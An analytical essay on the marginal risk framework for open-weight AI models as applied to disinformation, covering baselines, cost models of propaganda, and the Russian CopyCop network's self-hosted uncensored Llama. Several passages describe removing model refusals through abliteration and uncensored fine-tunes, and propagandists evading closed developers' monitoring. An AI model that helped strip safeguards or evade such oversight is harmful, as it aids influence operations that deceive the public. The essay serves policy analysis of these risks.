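# The marginal risk framework for open foundation models, applied to disinformation

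## What the framework asks, and what its authors said about disinformation

The marginal risk framework is a six-step method for judging how much misuse a developer adds by releasing a foundation model openly. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses such as writing text or making images. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* on 27 February 2024. The 25 authors came from 16 universities, companies and civil society groups, and some worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They presented a later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

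They wrote the paper for a US policy debate about models with widely available weights. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of these models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency within the department responsible for the work, asked the public more than 50 questions in February 2024. The paper came out about a week later. Its authors' summary, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Stanford HAI, 2024), attributes much of the disagreement over open models to imprecise claims about their effects on society.

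Disinformation, false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, had been part of this argument from early on. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four text-writing models, and held back the larger ones for months, in large part because it feared large-scale disinformation. By November it had released them all, and it reported finding no evidence of misuse during that time. The concern continued after GPT-2 and centres on influence operations, which are organised, usually covert campaigns to shift opinion or behaviour that may use disinformation.

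### Open models, closed models and the difference between them

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Kapoor and colleagues call a foundation model open if its weights are widely available, so that people can download, run and modify it. Their examples were Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The developer need not publish the training data or the code, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Every other model counts as closed, including models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that customers can use only through the developer's service. Kapoor and colleagues admit that this split is reductive, because releases fall along a gradient.

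They list five properties that set open models apart:

- broader access, because limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce
- greater customisability
- the ability to adapt and run the model on one's own hardware
- the developer's inability to withdraw the model once copies are out
- the developer's inability to monitor or moderate what people do with it

A propagandist who downloads an open model can therefore train away its refusals, producing a so-called uncensored model, and run it without appearing in the developer's logs. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse and cut off the user. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that customers can also strip safeguards from some closed models, using further training sold by the developer. They add that a company hosting open models for paying users knows which models they are running, so it can do some monitoring too.

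Marginal risk is the extra risk that comes with the open release. The paper defines it in words, as the increase in societal risk from intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". In symbols:

marginal risk = R(open release) − R(baseline)

R is the risk to society from one kind of misuse, and the baseline is the world used for comparison, such as one in which the same model exists but stays closed, or one with only search engines and human writers. Suppose influence operations would do 100 units of harm in the baseline world and 103 after the open release. The marginal risk is then 3. If the release helped defenders more than attackers, the marginal risk would be negative. Because the result depends on the baseline, a claim about marginal risk is incomplete unless it names one, and people disagree about which baseline is right.

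The authors' standard example of what happens without a comparison is an MIT study on biological risk, which Stanford HAI presents as a cautionary tale. In October 2023, the MIT researchers reported that open language models could give users information relevant to making pandemic pathogens, and urged policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights. They had not checked what a user could find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison with the models of the time, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

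### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework's steps from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system, how, and what could stop them.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and states who that someone is and what resources they have. For disinformation, a state agency with a payroll of writers is a different case from one person with a laptop.

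2. Existing risk. The analyst works out how much of the harm already occurs without open models. Here that means the reach and effect of the campaigns that governments and others already run.

3. Existing defences. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal. Against disinformation they are mostly the efforts of social media companies to find fake accounts and remove them, and the question is how well those efforts work.

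4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst now looks for what the open release changes. It may merely duplicate what people could get elsewhere, or create a problem that existing defences already handle. Or it may bring a new danger, or more of an old one than the defences can absorb. Evidence on disinformation would have to show propagandists gaining something from open models that survives contact with the platforms and makes a difference to the public.

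5. Ease of defence. Defenders respond to new threats, so the analyst estimates how readily they could strengthen what they have. Open models may help them. The paper mentions better disinformation detectors as one possibility.

6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of how capable models will become and how cheap they will be to run. An assessment of disinformation might assume, for instance, that platforms keep moderating as hard as they do now.

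The fourth step depends on the two before it. Someone who has not established how much disinformation already circulates, or how much of it the platforms stop, cannot work out how much open models add.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues picked seven kinds of misuse and one earlier study of each, and marked each step of the framework as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study may be sound on its own terms, but cannot by itself show that open models raise the risk to society.

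They also applied the steps, in a preliminary analysis, to two kinds of misuse. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. They rated its marginal risk as low. Attackers had used such tools for years, the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. Closed models offered little extra protection, since a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it.

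The other was non-consensual intimate imagery, where they rated the marginal risk as considerable. People could adapt open image models to produce sexual pictures of a specific person, then pass the adapted model to others who had no skill. There were already documented victims. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically recall them.

Disinformation resembles both cases. A request for a political post, like a request to check code, looks innocent whoever sends it, which weakens the case for closed models. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open text model, as they can from an open image model. Neither rating can therefore be applied to disinformation by analogy, and the authors did not apply the six steps to it.

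### What the paper and the brief say about disinformation

They scored one study, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which estimates how much money language models could save a propagandist. An appendix gives their reasons.

| Step | Score | Reasons given by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Clear | Propagandists can cheaply create content for influence operations |
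| Existing risk | Partial | Examples of mass posting by Chinese and Russian state bodies, but no analysis of their effect on society beyond the number of posts |
| Existing defences | Absent | Some reference to efforts by platforms and model developers, but no analysis of whether they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | Evidence of cheaper content, but nothing on demand for it, its real-world effect, the cost of distributing it, or whether open models help evade defences |
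| Ease of defence | Partial | A comparison of the cost of avoiding monitoring on closed and open models, but nothing on what platforms could do |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Clear | Stated assumptions about the actors, the relative costs of open and closed models, and the cost of evading monitoring |

Kapoor and colleagues are strict in marking evidence of marginal risk "absent" in Musser's study, since Musser did compare open with closed models and found a saving. They evidently also want some sign that the saving leads to harm. That is defensible given how they define marginal risk, but a reader who sees only the empty circle in their table could easily think that Musser had found nothing.

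In explaining that mark, the authors also claim that distribution, which includes maintaining fake profiles and evading moderation, probably costs an influence operation far more than writing does. They give no figure or reference for this. This claim is the closest the paper comes to an opinion on the size of the marginal risk of disinformation, and it appears in an appendix as a criticism of another study.

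The stronger statements come from an earlier document, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief of 13 December 2023. Nine of its ten authors later signed the 2024 paper. In four sentences on disinformation, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues grant that foundation models may make persuasive disinformation cheaper to produce, and that closed developers may be better placed to refuse requests for it. But they doubt that such refusals are technically feasible when it is so unclear what counts as disinformation. They write that "the key bottleneck for effective influence operations is not disinformation generation but disinformation dissemination", and conclude that online platforms are a better target for policy than models. They also say they are "unaware of empirical evidence that open foundation models increase societal susceptibility to disinformation campaigns".

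The bottleneck sentence is a claim about how influence operations work, which evidence could confirm or refute. If it is right, an open model that makes writing nearly free changes little, because writing was never what limited propagandists. The sentence about evidence describes only what the authors had seen by December 2023. It also covers only susceptibility, which is how easily a society falls for a campaign. Open models could increase the harm without changing susceptibility, by letting more groups run campaigns or letting the same groups run bigger ones.

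Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the brief, had discussed open models and disinformation in an earlier post, *The Llama Is Out of the Bag*. They thought the biggest threat was probably a model's ability to hold a personalised conversation, which can persuade far better than a single message sent to everyone. Neither the low cost of writing disinformation nor its wide distribution captures this danger. An analyst who chose it as the threat in step one would need quite different evidence in step four.

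### Why "not shown" is not "low"

Nobody has estimated the marginal risk of disinformation, so it could be small or large. Readers have often taken all this to mean that the risk is low, and the brief leans that way, but supporting that conclusion would require estimating both sides of the comparison, as the authors tried to do for vulnerability detection. How much the lack of evidence tells us depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked, and Kapoor and colleagues complained that they had not looked properly. Bommasani and colleagues likewise warn, just before their list of risks, that limited evidence does not mean that open models pose no risk. Stanford HAI adds that even real evidence of minimal marginal risk today would not settle the matter for later models.

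The word "marginal" has caused confusion because in ordinary English it means "slight". Commenting on the authors' blog post about the paper, a reader objected that the victims of a 25-million-dollar deepfake fraud would hardly call the risk low, and asked whether a repeat of the faked New Hampshire primary robocall in a general election would count as low risk. The authors replied that "marginal risk" meant the risk of open models compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet, not that the risk itself was marginal or low. They agreed that people should assess the risk proactively.

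Another reader asked how a study showing that language models help scale up spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim) could score nothing for evidence of marginal risk. The answer was that the study showed that models can write the emails, but not that the emails get past spam filters or that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. Musser's study of propaganda has the same gap.

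The framework would leave some questions open even if someone completed every step for disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues concede that it is not enough to determine whether to release a model, because it includes no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of keeping a model closed. It covers only known kinds of misuse, not dangers that nobody has thought of. It may show that model developers and social media companies need to act together, but it does not make them do so.

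The US government still took up the idea. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July after 332 public comments, treats risk as marginal risk throughout and concludes that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted. Its chapter on social harms, *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, quotes the paper's definition, describes assessments of whether open models pose a distinct disinformation risk as "mixed", and cites Kapoor and Narayanan for the view that the cost of creating disinformation is not the bottleneck.

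## Choosing the baseline and the burden of proof

Anyone assessing the disinformation risk of an open model must first decide who might misuse it and what that person would have done without it. Assessors can make both decisions without any data, but together these decisions can change the estimate of marginal risk from large to small.

### Who is spreading the disinformation

Governments ran large influence operations long before language models could write. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people in St Petersburg, some of whom posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 election. The Chinese government had its own employees write posts in bulk, and private firms sold similar services to politicians. All of this took a lot of manual writing, but people with a budget could pay for it.

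A state agency could therefore run its campaigns without an open model. The model might save it wages, improve its prose in foreign languages and keep its work out of a foreign company's logs. The assessor has to estimate how much bigger, better or harder to trace the model would make the agency's campaigns.

A commercial disinformation firm has to make a profit. If writing gets cheaper, it can charge less, and the extra harm may come from clients who could not previously afford a campaign. The firm also relies on the same tools from one job to the next, so a closed developer can do it real damage by banning its accounts, a risk it avoids by using an open model.

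A language model may make the most difference to a lone activist, who could never hire a team of writers. But a closed model could provide the same help, so an open one adds risk only if the closed one refuses and the activist cannot get around the refusal.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's own. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They think the largest open models mainly help well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An assessor considering the threat from an activist should therefore not assume that the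 activist has to do the technical work.

### Four baselines

Suppose influence operations cause 110 units of harm in the year after a new open release. The figures below are invented, and every row describes the same release.

| Baseline | Harm in that world | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Older tools and paid writers, with no language models | 100 | 10 |
| The same model, closed, with working monitoring | 102 | 8 |
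| The same model, closed, with safeguards that fail | 107 | 3 |
| The open models already released | 109 | 1 |

The comparison with older tools and paid writers shows how language models as a whole have affected disinformation. This baseline stays fixed, so assessors in different years can use it. But it attributes to the open release harm that closed models would have caused anyway.

A developer deciding whether to offer a model as a download or a paid service will find the comparison with a closed, monitored model more useful. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make this comparison in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* and conclude that open release tends to be riskier because users can remove the safeguards and train in new abilities unseen. On disinformation, Tse and colleagues add that a closed developer can attach a watermark or other label to its model's output. People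 running an open model can remove such labels, which makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to spot machine-made material. The closed model's advantage depends on how robust the label is, though, and a propagandist can reword a text by hand to get around it.

Monitoring may work much less well in practice. Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that closed releases are safer, and tell them to examine how well the safeguards work. Semafor, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks. If they could do that, monitoring seems unlikely to flag a request for fifty comments about a mayor. The whole value of monitoring in the table is the five-unit difference between the two closed worlds, so an assessor who assumes that monitoring works is assuming all of that benefit.

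Existing open models are the baseline closest to a propagandist's real options. Someone who can already download a model that writes well gains little from one that writes slightly better, so Tse and colleagues treat the added risk of a model that only duplicates what is cheap and available as minimal. But this baseline changes quickly. According to Semafor, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The lag for propaganda may differ, but a comparison with "existing open models" should specify a date.

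It is also the only one of the four baselines that describes the present world. The other three leave out the open models that people have already downloaded, and no developer can undo those downloads by keeping one more model closed.

### Small steps and a large total

This makes existing open models the natural baseline for a developer, and it is the one that critics object to most. If assessors compare each release only with the one before it, every step can look small while the total grows. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the harm from disinformation by 5%:

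1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If ten releases each add 5% to the harm that existed just before them, harm ends up about 63% above where it began. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would pass all ten. If the baseline stayed fixed at the starting year, the second release would already break the rule, because harm would then be 10.25% above the baseline. The increases also grow in absolute terms, so if harm starts at 100 units, the first release adds 5 and the tenth adds nearly 8. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for the related reason that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

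*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) defines two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by holding technology at its 2023 level, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

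The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls the problem "risk creep" in a 2025 report on risk thresholds. The report also gives two arguments against a fixed baseline: threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that alone keeps to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic was using both approaches at the time. It used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure a model's risk before safeguards, but reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones.

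Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticise provisions of that kind in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models in judging marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI justified this by arguing that once a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, their own strict safeguards do little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure how capable or well protected a rival's model is, and that the least careful company ends up setting the standard. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

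Transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a European principle under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a new signalling system generally replaces an old one, whereas a new open model is added to all the earlier ones.

There is also a moral objection that people who endanger others usually cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that someone else is doing the same. If two laboratories handle dangerous viruses carelessly, both are still to blame, and both should stop. Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but courts in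 some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

### Which criticisms apply to disinformation

Most of these critics have frontier developers and catastrophes in mind, and their points do not all carry over to propaganda.

The accumulation argument applies to disinformation, up to a limit. Ten open models could well do more harm together than any one of them appears to add. But a propagandist cannot save more than the whole cost of writing, so once writing is nearly free, the next release can save them little. Readers' limited attention also restricts how much harm additional posts can do. A steady 5% increase per release is therefore more plausible for abilities that are still improving, such as holding a persuasive conversation, than for writing posts.

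The difficulty of judging a rival's model mostly disappears when the model is open, since anyone can download and test it. The worry about the least careful company applies mainly to the decision to publish weights, and less to an open model's safeguards, because users can remove those whatever the developer does.

Williams and colleagues also list conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Bad actors must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Propagandists can easily learn about open models because developers advertise them. Switching is easy for a state agency that already runs an open model, but harder for an activist used to a chatbot. The third condition seems least likely to hold, because a campaign may use one model for text and another for pictures.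 A new open image model could then add more risk than a comparison with existing text models would suggest.

The moral objection is somewhat weaker for open models, because a careless laboratory creates the danger itself, while the developer of an open model mostly serves harmless users and does damage only when someone else decides to deceive. But "others have already released one" is still a poor defence on its own, because a developer can share responsibility for a harm that would have happened anyway.

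### Who has to prove what

Even a careful estimate will leave doubt, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime. Seger and colleagues urge caution. They accept that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI up to 2023, and that the models of the time arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers. But they expect some later models to be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and they list highly persuasive, personalised disinformation at scale among the abilities that could present extreme risks. They want developers to deliberate before releasing a model because a release cannot be undone. AISI makes the same point about models with dangerous hacking abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

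Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should first reduce the uncertainty about marginal risk, and that policymakers should consider further measures if the risk proves significant. One measure they suggest is strengthening the targets of misuse, which for disinformation would mean the platforms. They warn that open developers may be unable to comply with rules that hold them responsible for what users do, and that restrictions could deprive the public of the research, competition and outside scrutiny that open models allow. But they also acknowledge that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Anyone who opposes restrictions until harm is proven can therefore expect critics to ask for proof that releasing the models is beneficial.

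The disagreement comes down to a rough inequality. Holding a model back for a while is worthwhile if

p × H > B

where p is the chance that the delay reveals a reason to keep the model closed, H is the harm this would prevent, and B is the benefit that people lose by waiting. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, H is so large that a tiny p is enough. Most disinformation does less damage, and platforms can take down a campaign after it starts, although a country can seldom rerun an election. The case for waiting is correspondingly weaker, unless the model can do something that existing propaganda cannot. It is weaker still if an equally good open model is already out, since keeping the new one closed would not undo the earlier release.

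Developers can raise p by releasing in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through a service, and released the weights last. For disinformation, the useful stage is probably the service, because the developer can then watch what real customers ask for.

If a lack of evidence counts in favour of release, then so does the difficulty of monitoring open models, which is a weakness of demanding evidence. Platforms can find fake accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts, but they may not be able to identify the model.

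Kapoor and colleagues can answer much of the criticism about baselines from their own text. Their steps on existing risk and existing defences concern a world without open models, so a developer that compares its release only with last month's open model is not following the framework. They also allow "possibly hypothetical" baselines, which could include the world as it was in some earlier year. They do not offer the framework as a way to decide whether to release a model, so they need not defend the view that a small marginal risk entitles a developer to release one.

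A harder problem for the framework is that it leaves the assessor free to choose the baseline. Its fourth step measures marginal risk against the status quo, which every release changes, so a developer who wants a low figure can pick the baseline that produces it. The sixth step would require the developer to state that assumption, but the framework doesn't require figures for other baselines or a running total of the risk added by successive releases.

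### What to write down

An assessor can close most of that gap by recording four things next to any estimate:

- the actor, described closely enough to show what they could already do, such as a firm of twenty people that sells campaigns in three languages
- the baseline, including how often the monitoring works if the comparison is with a closed model
- the date, and which open models people could download by then
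- the running total since a fixed year

A fixed year of 2023 may suit developers worried about biological weapons, but 2018 is a cleaner starting point for propaganda, because OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 by 2019 and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Much else has changed since 2018, including how platforms moderate, so the total should cover only the part of the change that open models caused. Adding up the estimates for each release could count some harm twice, because a propagandist who switches to a newer model is still running the same campaign. It is safer to compare today's whole set of open models directly with the fixed year.

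## Estimating what open weights save a propagandist

After an assessor has chosen an actor and a baseline, the framework's fourth step is to work out what the open model changes. For disinformation, the change in writing costs is the easiest to measure. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the cost of producing short social media posts by hand, with a closed model, and with an open model.

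### The cost of one post

A hand-written post costs w/L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser took his figures from press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. He drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. A post could cost from $0.06 to $1.91, and the average was $0.44.

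If a language model writes the drafts, someone still has to read them and throw out the bad ones. A usable post then costs

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

where α is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing by p adds the cost of the rejected drafts. If running the model costs almost nothing, it beats hand writing whenever α is greater than 1/p. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer can therefore reject almost four drafts in five and still save money.

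The weakest number is α, because Musser had no data on propagandists at work. He used a range of 2 to 10, based roughly on studies of programmers using code-completion tools. On average, the model began to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable. This break-even point ranged from 12% to 51% across the middle 95% of his simulations, mostly because α was uncertain. A highly reliable model cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

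For a campaign of 10 million posts and a model whose output is usable 75% of the time, Musser estimated an average saving of $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. In the incomplete data that Twitter released for 2018 to 2021, he found only three countries with more than 10 million posts: Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Russia had about 5 million, which would put its saving at roughly $1.5 million over three years. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency alone had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014. Even if the Twitter data omit most of Russia's activity, the saving looks modest for a state.

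### What monitoring adds to the cost

For a closed model, Musser assumes that each draft has a probability λ of getting the propagandist detected and banned, and that each detection costs P. He sets P at the cost of the half-hour to two hours a worker might need to regain access, which averages $6.84. Monitoring then adds λP/p to the cost of a usable post, because each usable post takes an average of 1/p drafts and even rejected drafts can lead to detection.

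A propagandist using a monitored closed model will switch once another method becomes cheaper, which limits how much monitoring can cost them. If the only alternative is writing posts by hand, the limit is high. Musser estimates that a developer would have to detect about 4% of drafts to make a propagandist give up a closed model whose output is usable 75% of the time. Across 10 million posts, monitoring could cost the propagandist up to about $3.5 million if the closed model were very good.

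An open model sharply lowers the maximum that monitoring a closed model can add to a propagandist's costs. If the best open model works 90% as well as the closed one, Musser finds that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the same campaign. Elsewhere he gives $740,000 for an open model with 70% usable output, but this appears inconsistent with his formula, which yields about $95,000 if 75% of the closed model's output is usable.

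His penalty may be much too low, since it covers only the time lost. A developer that catches an influence operation can also warn the platforms, and the propagandist may then lose accounts that took years to build. If each detection cost $500 and one draft in a thousand were detected, the average cost of a post would rise by 67 cents at 75% usable output, which is more than it costs to write the post by hand. Avoiding exposure could be worth more to a propagandist than everything else in the model.

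Open models have set-up costs, which matter most in small campaigns. Musser supposes that $600 of further training gives an open model 85% usable output. It then becomes cheaper than an equally good closed model, whose monitoring catches one draft in a thousand, after about 130,000 posts. If a state instead trained its own model from scratch for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, it would recover the expense only after about 410 million posts, even if every draft were usable. The Chinese government may post that many comments in a year, but they come at least partly from scattered officials, none of whom would gain much by paying for a model. Musser concludes that states have little economic reason to train a model for propaganda when they can adapt an open one.

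### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that writing a post by hand costs $0.44, α is 5 and IC is $0.01. Suppose also that half of the open model's drafts are usable, compared with three-quarters of the closed model's.

Open model: (0.088 + 0.01) / 0.5 = $0.196 a post

Closed model: (0.088 + 0.01) / 0.75 = $0.131 a post

How much the open model saves depends on what the propagandist would otherwise have done.

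| Alternative to the open model | Cost per post | Saving from the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $0.440 | $0.244 |
| Closed model, no monitoring | $0.131 | None; the open model costs $0.065 more |
| Closed model that catches 1 draft in 50 | $0.313 | $0.117 |
| Closed model that catches 1 draft in 20 | $0.440, because the propagandist goes back to writing by hand | $0.244 |
| An earlier open model that is just as good | $0.196 | None |

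The third and fourth rows depend on the detection rate, which Musser had to leave as an unknown.

Without the open model, monitoring could raise the closed model's cost by up to $0.309 before the propagandist switched to writing by hand. With the open model available, they switch to it once monitoring adds $0.065. The developer therefore has to catch only one draft in 140 to drive them away, instead of one in 30, but they can then use the open model to write posts at less than half the cost of a human.

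### Cheaper and better models since 2023

Musser's prices date from the months after GPT-4 came out, when a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent on OpenAI's largest model. He allowed for costs up to ten times higher for propagandists running models on their own equipment. By 2025, uncensored models of the most common size, about 8 billion parameters, could run on a mid-range home graphics card, and compressed versions could run on a phone. Lower running costs hardly change the example, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. Even if IC fell to zero, a post from the open model would still cost $0.176.

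Better drafts matter more. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, cites the International AI Safety Report for the estimate that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If the open model in the example improved from 50% to 70% usable output, its posts would cost $0.14 each, and the propagandist would switch to it before monitoring added a full cent per post to the closed model's cost. A further improvement to 75% would save less than one more cent per post.

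The largest saving comes from dropping the human reviewer, which cuts the cost per post from 44 cents to about one cent. A $600 set-up then pays for itself after roughly 1,400 posts. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need human review, except those that only wanted to distract people and did not care about the quality of each post. Better models make it easier to skip review, although the operator risks publishing embarrassing mistakes.

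### The supply of uncensored models

Propagandists can choose from thousands of ready-made uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for labels such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The number of distinct models is smaller, since many repositories hold repackaged copies and one account hosted 1,593 repositories. The download figure is also not a count of users, because one person may download the same model many times. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads.

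Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests, some for election disinformation, to 20 altered models and five originals. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the originals with 19.2%. But the originals complied about 30% of the time with the misinformation requests connected with EU rules. He wrote these requests to be unsafe, so a propagandist who asks for an ordinary political post may not need an uncensored model.

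In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by "abliteration", one way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. A free tool called Heretic now automates the process and can finish in a few minutes.

### CopyCop: a state-backed network with its own models

If Musser's figures are right, a propagandist planning a long campaign should prefer an open model to a monitored closed one. The Russian network CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, appears to have chosen an open model. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, the network had created more than 300 websites that year by September. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future believes that John Mark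 Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It cites *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU paid for his language-model servers.

The evidence that those servers run an altered open model is circumstantial, but it comes from several places:

- In January 2025 Dougan told a round table in Moscow about an uncensored version of Meta's Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
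- An article on one of the sites that February still contained a chatbot's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. The closest Llama model has a cutoff of March 2023, and chatbots often get this date slightly wrong.
- In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines.
- A web address linked to him hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with such models.

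Recorded Future names two likely models, both uncensored versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It chose them partly because they were the most popular of their kind, so the exact model is an educated guess. The evidence that the model was self-hosted is much stronger.

Dougan's public remarks suggest a different motive from the one Musser emphasises. He complained that Western models were biased against Russian news, and Recorded Future does not report that a developer's ban drove him away. In Musser's terms, p was low for the articles he wanted. A propagandist who can train an open model to do better will choose it even if nobody monitors the closed one. So although CopyCop is good evidence that propagandists will use open models, it is weak evidence that monitoring pushes them to.

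The models also left stray text in published articles. Besides the remark about January 2023, articles contained a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary" and a request for the operator to clarify the instructions. Recorded Future thinks removing a model's refusals may have made it worse at following instructions. But when Sokhansanj tested altered models, only 0.6% of responses failed outright and another 2.6% were nonsense. His test used single questions, whereas CopyCop asked for articles in a strict data format, which may be too hard for a small model with or without its safeguards. A reviewer would have caught these mistakes, so the network was evidently publishing at least some articles unread.

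### What the open model added for CopyCop

Recorded Future lists self-hosted models among CopyCop's new techniques, but judges that there were "only marginal improvements" in the network's methods. It rates CopyCop's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. CopyCop's stories routinely reached categories three and four, spreading across several social media platforms and sometimes into the mainstream press. At least one story reached category five, which means that prominent public figures repeated it.

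This reach cannot be credited to Llama. The sites carry a large volume of ordinary news that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. They also carry targeted stories, such as forged documents and deepfaked whistleblowers, which the think tank and Dougan likely prepare and friendly influencers then spread. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had been used for original CopyCop stories or had come up on social media. The rest were just republishing news. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) had also found little or no sharing of the network's new AI-generated articles, though many of the sites were then only weeks old.

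The rewritten news helps less directly, by making a fake outlet look like a working newspaper when someone clicks on the one story that matters. The GRU could have hired people to do this, but an open model let a small team fill hundreds of sites, and publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time, without giving a Western company any record of the work. An unmonitored closed model would have offered the same scale, so the open model's only advantages over it would be secrecy and the freedom to retrain the model.

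State money also mattered less to CopyCop's writing than it seems. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on equipment that an activist could buy, so open weights make this part of the operation available to people who could never have paid for it, although they would still lack CopyCop's forgers and influencers.

CopyCop is an unusually well-documented case, largely because Dougan talks to journalists and his sites published their mistakes. Recorded Future says another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably produces even more content, but does not identify a model behind it. When NPR collected examples of people misusing altered models in 2026, it found pornography, a query about explosives in a pro-ISIS chat room and advice for phone scammers, but reported no influence operation. Since open models leave no logs with a developer, a more careful operator could use one for years without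 anyone knowing. The small number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many there are.

### The costs outside Musser's model

Musser largely agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that distribution probably costs more than writing. He models only content generation, and notes in a footnote that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing the content. He leaves out the cost of accounts because he has in mind an established propaganda outlet that has already paid for them and is deciding whether to start using language models. That is reasonable for an outlet whose accounts survive, but platforms keep removing them, and replacements cost money.

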